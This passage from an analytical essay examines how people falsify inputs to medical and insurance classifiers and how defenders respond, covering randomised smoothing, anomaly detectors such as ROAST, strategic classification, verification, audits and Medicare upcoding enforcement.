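Kireev and colleagues point out that existing methods for training robust trees limit the change to each feature separately. This simplifies the calculations but doesn't limit the total cost of the changes. On a form with ten yes/no questions, a rule that lets someone change any answer also lets them change all ten. A tree trained under this rule has to withstand far more false answers than most people would try to give, so it is likely to lose accuracy.

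### Random smoothing and monotone scores

Randomised smoothing can directly limit the number of false answers, and it works with any type of model. The defender runs the model on many randomly disturbed copies of a record and takes a majority vote. For images, the disturbance is usually numerical noise, but in a questionnaire that would turn a "no" into something like 0.3. One solution is to hide most of the answers at random instead.

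Suppose a form has 20 questions and the model classifies the respondent from only four answers at a time. It casts one vote for each of the 4,845 possible sets of four, and the class with the most votes wins. Each answer appears in a fifth of the sets, so one false answer can change at most 20 per cent of the votes. If more than 70 per cent of the votes are for "high risk", one false answer cannot change the decision.

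| False answers | Share of sets containing at least one | Vote needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | more than 70.0% |
| 2 | 36.8% | more than 86.8% |
| 3 | 50.9% | impossible |

If the model used only two answers at a time, three lies would affect 28.4 per cent of the sets, and a vote above 78.4 per cent would be enough for a certificate. However, a model that uses two answers will usually be less accurate than one that uses four. Longer forms may have too many sets to try, so the defender has to sample them. The certificate then holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

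A monotone score can move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, a designer could require that adding a diagnosis never lowers a patient's predicted risk. An attacker could then no longer lower the score by adding harmless-looking codes, but could still lower it by leaving codes out. The rule doesn't protect against upcoding, where the attacker wants to raise the score.

Monotone scores also make it easier to certify that a record can't be altered to evade the model. If each feature has its own limit, the worst case is the record in which every changeable feature has the permitted value most favourable to evasion. A defender can check that one record, and if the model still flags it, the model will flag every other permitted combination.

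Requiring that a model's predicted risk never fall as BMI rises makes the model less accurate if true risk does fall over part of the range. Suppose 6 per cent of 100 underweight people die within four years, compared with 2 per cent of 900 people of normal weight. The model can't give the underweight group a higher risk than the normal group, so the best it can do is predict 2.4 per cent for both, which badly understates the danger for underweight people. If risk really did rise steadily with BMI, the rule would reduce accuracy little or not at all.

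### Detecting altered records

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for suspicious records before they reach it. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a detector trained on diagnostic attributes. These are calculated with a surrogate, a model built to imitate the one being protected. In tests on 22 tabular datasets, with four types of model and various attacks, the detector missed between 2 and 10 per cent of altered records. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of altered records it catches and the share of unaltered ones it lets through, was above 0.94.

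This measure gives both groups equal weight, so it can make the detector's alarms seem much more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are altered, and its detector correctly classifies 94 per cent of each group. It catches 94 altered claims but also flags 594 honest ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. The insurer could have staff review all 688 flagged claims, but it couldn't fairly reject them automatically.

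*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors for data from patient monitors. In its main example, a sensor sends a diabetic patient's glucose reading to a phone every five minutes, and a model predicts future levels to help choose an insulin dose. An attacker who has broken into the connection raises the readings, so the system may recommend insulin the patient doesn't need.

Their method addresses the fact that patients differ. A detector trained on everyone learns that high glucose is often normal, because for some patients it is, and then misses false high readings. ROAST instead trains the detector on the patients whom an attack affects least:

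1. Simulate an attack on every patient.
2. Score each moment by the squared difference between the true and altered readings, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that measurement relates to the outcome.
3. Group patients whose scores follow a similar pattern over time, and pick the group with the lower typical score.
4. Train the detector on that group's unaltered readings together with altered versions of them.

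The glucose data cover 12 patients, three of whom formed the less vulnerable group. The team also used hospital data on death and sepsis. With ROAST, detectors caught on average 16.2 per cent more of the altered readings in black-box attacks, and 3.93 per cent more in white-box attacks, than with training on everyone's unaltered data. These are relative increases, so a detector that caught half of the altered readings would catch about 58 per cent after a 16.2 per cent rise. ROAST also did better than training on all patients with altered readings included, or on random groups of the same size. The choice of patients therefore seems to matter, although the glucose result rests on a group of only three people.

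Two details of the experiment make the detectors hard to judge. Elnawawy and colleagues set two of their three main detectors to treat half of the training data as anomalous. This suits ROAST, whose training data are half altered. With the same setting, a detector trained only on unaltered readings would flag roughly half of the ordinary readings, or about 144 a day for each glucose sensor, so its precision is easy to match. The nearest-neighbour detector had the largest gain on the glucose data, 27.8 per cent, but it was also the only type to lose precision, so it may have caught more attacks partly by raising more alarms.

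In the hospital data on deaths, the attack changed pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, but the highest rate in the unaltered data was 130. A rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every altered reading with no false alarms, so one detector's 89.8 per cent gain on these data is weak evidence for a more elaborate method.

### Attackers who know about the detector

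Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and makes no attempt to avoid it. That is reasonable for a first test, but an attacker who learns of the detector can include it in the attack. Instead of minimising only the loss for the class they want, they would minimise:

loss for the wanted class + λ × anomaly score

A larger λ makes the altered record look more normal but usually reduces the effect on the prediction. An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. The 2025 detector worked on both known and unknown types of attack, but detecting an unfamiliar type is a different test from detecting an attack designed to evade that particular detector.

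An attacker who does not know how the detector works may still be able to get past it by trying repeatedly. If the detector misses 10 per cent of altered records and the attacker can prepare ten versions that would all fool the classifier, the chance that at least one gets past the detector is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With a miss rate of 2 per cent, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that the ten results are independent, but versions of the same patient's record tend to be similar, so the real chance would probably be lower. An insurer can also reduce it by investigating after the first alarm, whereas an online calculator that allows repeated attempts lets the attacker try all ten versions.

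A detector can be useful even if an informed attacker can evade it. An attacker who has to keep a false glucose reading below 200 to avoid an alarm can do less harm than one who can use a reading of 400. An adaptive test of ROAST could measure the largest error in the insulin recommendation that an attacker can cause without setting off the detector. This would be more useful to a hospital than knowing the share of attacks it catches when attackers don't try to evade it.

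A detector that uses only the submitted record cannot distinguish some false questionnaire answers from true ones, however it is tuned. If Person A denies having hypertension, the altered record describes a 52-year-old with a BMI of 31, poor self-rated health and normal blood pressure. Another patient could truthfully submit the same record, so the detector must pass both or flag both. It would need outside information, such as a list of A's prescriptions, to tell them apart.

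## Defences that anticipate manipulation or verify the inputs

When a false record looks exactly like another patient's true one, the operator of a health classifier can only choose a decision rule that accounts for some people misreporting, or check the answers against something other than the form.

### A rule that people respond to

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game in which a "Jury" first publishes a classifier f that labels each record 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A "Contestant" with the true record x then submits the record y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Going from reject to accept raises f by 2, so a Contestant whose true record would be rejected changes it only if the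 cost of reaching an accepted record is less than 2. The Jury anticipates these changes and chooses f to be as accurate as possible after people have made them.

"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs of changing features. Hardt and colleagues give a fast and nearly optimal method for separable costs, where each state is assigned a number and the cost of a change is the difference between two numbers, as with the price of extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to local optima, meaning rules that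 no small adjustment would improve. Both hardness results are for the worst case, and the designer of a four-question score can still work out how people would respond to each possible threshold.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and its assumptions about how hard features are to change were partly wrong.

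### Moving the threshold

The simplest defence is to move the threshold by as much as an attacker can move the score. If nobody can lower their log-odds by more than b, anyone whose true log-odds are above 0 will still submit a record that scores above −b, so flagging every record above −b catches them all.

In the invented clinic, suppose staff verify age, BMI and hypertension, so patients can misreport only self-rated health. Misreporting can then lower their log-odds by at most 0.7, so the new threshold is −0.7, a probability of 0.33. Person A, who lowers their log-odds from 0.16 to −0.54 by denying poor health, is now flagged because they are still above the threshold.

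The new threshold also affects people who had no reason to lie under the old one. Person C is 60, with a BMI of 30, hypertension and good self-rated health. Person D is 55, with a BMI of 35, no hypertension and poor self-rated health. Both have true log-odds of −0.3, so the old threshold did not flag them but the new one does. D now has a reason to lie, because reporting good health would lower the calculated log-odds to −1.0 and avoid the flag. C already reports good health, so C cannot avoid the flag this way.

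Applying the stricter threshold only to people who deny poor health would spare D, but it is equivalent to adding 0.7 to the score of everyone who answers "no", which cancels the effect of the question. The result would be the same if the clinic left the question out, and C would still be flagged.

Whether the stricter threshold is worth using depends on how many people lie. In a hypothetical clinic, 40 patients with true log-odds between 0 and 0.7 avoid being flagged by lying, while 200 honest patients have log-odds between −0.7 and 0. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the scores are evenly spread, about 23 of the 40 and 83 of the 200 have the disease. By moving the threshold, the clinic finds these 106 people but adds 134 false alarms, so it makes more errors than before. It might accept the extra errors if missing a case were much worse than a false alarm, but then it should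 have had a lower threshold even without any liars.

### The burden on honest people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such rules cost the people who deserve a favourable decision. A person's individual burden is the least they would have to spend to get that decision, and the social burden is the average over everyone who deserves it:

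social burden = average of [ min c(x, x′) over every x′ that the rule accepts ], across people with y = 1

In the clinic, a favourable decision means not being flagged. If C and D are both healthy, D's burden is telling one lie, whereas C would have to lower their BMI by five units, which means losing about 15 kg at a height of 1.75 m.

Milli and colleagues prove that as an institution makes its threshold stricter, its accuracy after people respond rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the ordinary threshold also imposes a higher burden. The reasonable choices therefore range from the ordinary threshold to the most accurate one, and Milli and colleagues argue that the best will usually lie somewhere in between. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the institution becomes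 more accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets the designer control the trade-off between accuracy and burden.

The proof assumes that the cost of a change depends only on how much it improves the person's apparent chance of a good outcome. C and D would then face the same cost, since they start from the same log-odds and need to reach the same threshold. On a questionnaire their costs differ, because only D can tick a box. The general warning still applies to health forms, but the burden there falls most heavily on people who have no unfavourable answers left to hide.

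### Rewarding better health instead of better answers

Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by the person's original record, so they treat every change as gaming. An insurer that moves its threshold to exclude applicants who understate their blood pressure by 15 points will also refuse the better rate to applicants whose treatment has really lowered their blood pressure by 15 points.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan find that no scoring rule can encourage real effort if people could put the same effort into something else that improves their features more. If applicants type in their own weight, for example, typing a lower number always takes less effort than dieting. Making BMI count for more in the score only increases the benefit of entering a false number.

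When a nurse weighs the applicant, dieting becomes a useful way to lower the recorded weight, although drinking nothing that morning also lowers it a little. A blood test for glycated haemoglobin is harder to influence at the last minute because it reflects average glucose over two or three months. The designer should look for features that are easiest to improve by improving the person's health.

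### When patients don't know the rule

All of this assumes that people know the rule, know what changing their features would take, and choose the best response. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to do so. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) lists several reasons. The classifier may be too complicated to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. People may also not know how one feature affects another, or may misjudge the rule because of psychological biases.

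A patient who doesn't know the threshold may give a false answer that doesn't change the result, or give three when one would be enough. Others will answer honestly even when one false answer would change their result. The soldiers in the study by Fear and colleagues seem to have played down their symptoms generally instead of aiming just below the cut-off, which is closer to this behaviour than to what the game predicts. If patients behave this way, moving the threshold by the full 0.7 would burden every honest person near it to prevent lies that few patients tell.

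Moving the classifier's threshold will not change the answers of people who lie out of embarrassment. Modelling manipulation as a game is much more realistic for private Medicare insurers, who have the payment formula, millions of records and a financial reason to study both.

### Measuring costs with smartphones in Kenya

To anticipate manipulation, designers need to know what each change costs. Kireev and colleagues named this need as the main limitation of their own defence. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured such costs in a field experiment with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi. They gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that imitated "digital credit" apps, which use people's phone habits to decide whether to lend to them. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

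In a study with a pre-registered analysis plan, researchers paid people to change particular phone habits and used their responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. They then trained a decision rule that accounted for this difficulty. It performed better than rules from ordinary machine learning when people had a reason to manipulate their behaviour.

Knowing how hard each habit is to change helps a lender decide how much to rely on it. Suppose that paying people 10 shillings for each extra daily call leads them to add five calls on average, while the same payment for each extra evening at home leads them to add only one evening. If both habits predict repayment equally well, the lender should rely more on evenings at home, but it doesn't need to ignore calls. If everyone added exactly five calls, the lender could subtract five from every total and lose no information. The harm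 comes from differences in how many calls people add, because someone with 15 calls may normally make 15, or may normally make eight and have added seven.

The experiment wasn't about health, and its estimates of how hard it is to manipulate features don't apply to medical questionnaires. People in Kenya had to change how they used their phones, whereas a smoker can deny smoking without quitting. Researchers could still adapt the procedure by paying volunteers for a low score on a mock health form, warning some that their answers may be checked, and recording which answers they falsify. This would be safer than encouraging lies on real medical records, but it wouldn't reproduce the embarrassment and fear of losing insurance cover that affect real patients.

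### Checking the answers

Verification catches some false answers no matter how well the attacker understands the model. For example, a clinic can check a patient's claim not to smoke by testing saliva or urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. But the test can also be positive for someone who uses nicotine patches, and negative for a smoker who stopped a week or two earlier.

Even an accurate test raises some false alarms, as a detector does. If 50 of 1,000 applicants who say they don't smoke are lying, a test that catches 96 per cent of the liars and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest applicants will flag 48 liars and 19 honest people. The insurer should therefore run a second, different test before it penalises anyone.

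Linked records can settle some questions that the form leaves open. If Person A denies hypertension but collects blood pressure tablets every month, the clinic has a reason to ask again. It shouldn't assume that Person A lied, since doctors prescribe some of these drugs for other conditions. An empty record is even weaker evidence, because many people with hypertension have never been diagnosed.

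Repeated measurement addresses selective reporting. In the earlier example, a clinic took readings of 145, 138 and 130 and sent the insurer only the lowest. If readings vary around a patient's usual pressure with a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest of three will be about 7 points too low on average. Sending all three directly to the insurer removes this advantage, and their average is more reliable than any single reading. In this example the average is 138, which still gives "standard risk", so the clinic's choice of reading did not change the decision. Taking the readings on unannounced days would also make it harder to lower them by taking a single tablet beforehand.

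These checks can expose private information and delay decisions. An insurer verifying an answer about hypertension needs only a yes or no, but a full list of prescriptions might also reveal treatment for depression or HIV. A pharmacy database that returned only the yes or no would protect more of the patient's privacy. Tests also take time, which matters much more for urgent treatment than for a life insurance application. When treatment is urgent, a hospital can treat the patient first and check the claim afterwards.

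A loss of candour is harder to prevent. Some patients surveyed by Levy and colleagues already withheld information to keep it out of their medical record. If patients learn that insurers use those records to check their answers, they may tell their doctors less, which would make the records less useful for both care and verification. The risk is greatest for screening questions about mental health or drug use, which are meant to offer help. I expect checks to do more good in payment decisions, where money depends on the answer.

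### When a lie stops paying

Checking everyone is expensive, but occasional audits can deter manipulation if the penalty is high enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that a designer who controls only the rule has to reduce the weight of a fakeable feature or drop it, even if it predicts well for honest people. Adding audits may allow the designer to keep it.

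Let G be the gain from a false answer, p the chance that an audit detects it, and L everything the person loses if caught, including the gain itself. On average the lie is worth G − pL, so it doesn't pay when:

p × L ≥ G

The applicant in the insurance example saves $900 by denying that they smoke. If the insurer takes back only the $900, L equals G and the lie is unprofitable only if detection is certain. If the insurer also imposes a penalty of $3,600, L is $4,500 and a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough. The applicant earlier valued the risk of losing cover at $400, which was an estimate of pL and was too low to deter them.

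Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also allow for an honest way to qualify. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so L is 2. An applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 in total, so the applicant fakes. At 40 per cent, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20 per cent, where both options cost 0.6. By the same formula, an applicant with no honest route would keep faking until the chance of detection reached 40 per cent. An insurer that gives a discount for completing a stop-smoking programme could therefore need fewer audits.

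In this model, whether people lie depends only on the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing $90,000 deters lying as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing $4,500. With the same error rate, the first policy accuses far fewer honest people but could ruin those it does accuse. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm to honest people prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers frequent checks and milder penalties. They also find that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters lying, because any more adds false accusations without changing behaviour. Their main model assumes that people know the audit rate. It also assumes that large lies are no easier to detect than small ones, which is doubtful for body weight.

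### Medicare's audits

The deterrence condition is difficult to meet in practice, as audits of private Medicare plans show. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, audits these plans by asking for medical records that support the diagnoses it paid for. According to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS sets sights on enhancing MA auditing efforts*, the agency used to audit about 60 plans a year and 35 records per plan, and its last significant recoveries followed the audit of payments for 2007. In May 2025, CMS (2025) announced that it would audit all eligible plans each year, about 550 in total, and review up to 200 records per plan.

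With about 34.9 million people in these plans, the average plan has roughly 63,000 members. Under the old system, a particular member had about a 1 in 16,500 chance of being checked by CMS in a given year. Under the new one, the chance is about 1 in 315 in a plan with a sample of 200. If a false diagnosis brings in $3,400 and CMS recovers money only for the members it samples, false diagnoses would remain profitable unless the insurer lost about $1.07 million for each one detected.

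CMS improves these odds by targeting its sample. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026) explains that, for 2020 payments, the agency samples from the quarter of members whose risk scores its models predict an audit would reduce most. In an average plan, each of these members would have about a 1 in 79 chance of being checked. The necessary loss would then fall to about $270,000, which is still far more than any plausible penalty for a single diagnosis.

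Extrapolation would increase the amount a plan has to repay. If an audit of 200 randomly chosen members found an average overpayment of $300, the plan would repay $60,000 without extrapolation, or $18.9 million if CMS applied that average to all 63,000 members. When CMS samples only from a high-risk group, it can fairly extrapolate only to that group.

The agency's power to extrapolate is in dispute. A 2023 rule allowed it for payments from 2018 onwards, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025. An appeal court heard the government's case on 5 October 2026, and Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*, reports that the judges seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper procedure. In November 2026, CMS proposed extrapolation again. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) says that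 CMS has begun audits for 2018 to 2021 and for 2023 and 2024 but has released no findings and expects to issue the first by the end of 2026. CMS is accepting comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

Insurers also object that CMS would not adjust for errors in traditional Medicare's records, which it uses to estimate the payment formula. Suppose a disease costs $3,000 a year to treat, but one in ten patients with its code in traditional Medicare doesn't have it. The formula would then pay about $2,700 for the code. An insurer that could keep payments only for confirmed cases would receive $2,700 for each patient whose treatment costs $3,000. The size of this effect has to be measured, and missing codes in traditional Medicare can have the opposite effect.

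EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS estimates the audit changes would bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments. This is less than half of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026, but MedPAC's figure includes diagnoses that the medical record supports, and audits can't recover money for those.

Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that the health department's inspector general audited two plans and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. In January 2026 the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018. KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in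 Trump plan* (2026) puts the alleged improper payments at about $1 billion. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. If the allegations were correct, it repaid about 56 cents of each dollar it gained, so the practice would have been profitable even if detection had been certain, leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation.

An audit of this kind compares a code with the medical record, so it can't detect an error that is already in the record. If an AI scribe wrongly writes a diagnosis into the clinical note, the note will appear to support the claim.

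In January 2026, CMS also proposed removing a feature that insurers can influence by ignoring diagnoses that come only from chart reviews with no link to a recorded visit. This would need no audits, but it would exclude any true diagnoses found in this way. Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, told KIOS that he suspected insurers might eventually find a way around the restriction.

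### Keeping the rule secret

An operator could instead hide the model and hope that people can't work out what to change. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy, but call it "not a robust solution", because details can leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Limiting the number of queries and returning only the decision would slow an attacker.

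Keeping the rule secret gives little protection against those who gain most from manipulating it, because a billing company sees thousands of approvals and denials and can learn from them. A patient may see one decision in ten years, yet has the greatest need to know the rule to contest it. If the clinic flags Person C and won't say why, C can't tell whether it used the wrong BMI, recorded hypertension by mistake or moved the threshold to catch other people's lies. C also can't find out which change in health would alter the decision.

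The operator can show people the values it holds about them, name the ones that counted most and let them correct mistakes with evidence, without releasing the classifier's exact weights. This tells a dishonest applicant which answers to falsify, so it works best for features that the operator verifies, such as BMI when a nurse weighs the applicant.
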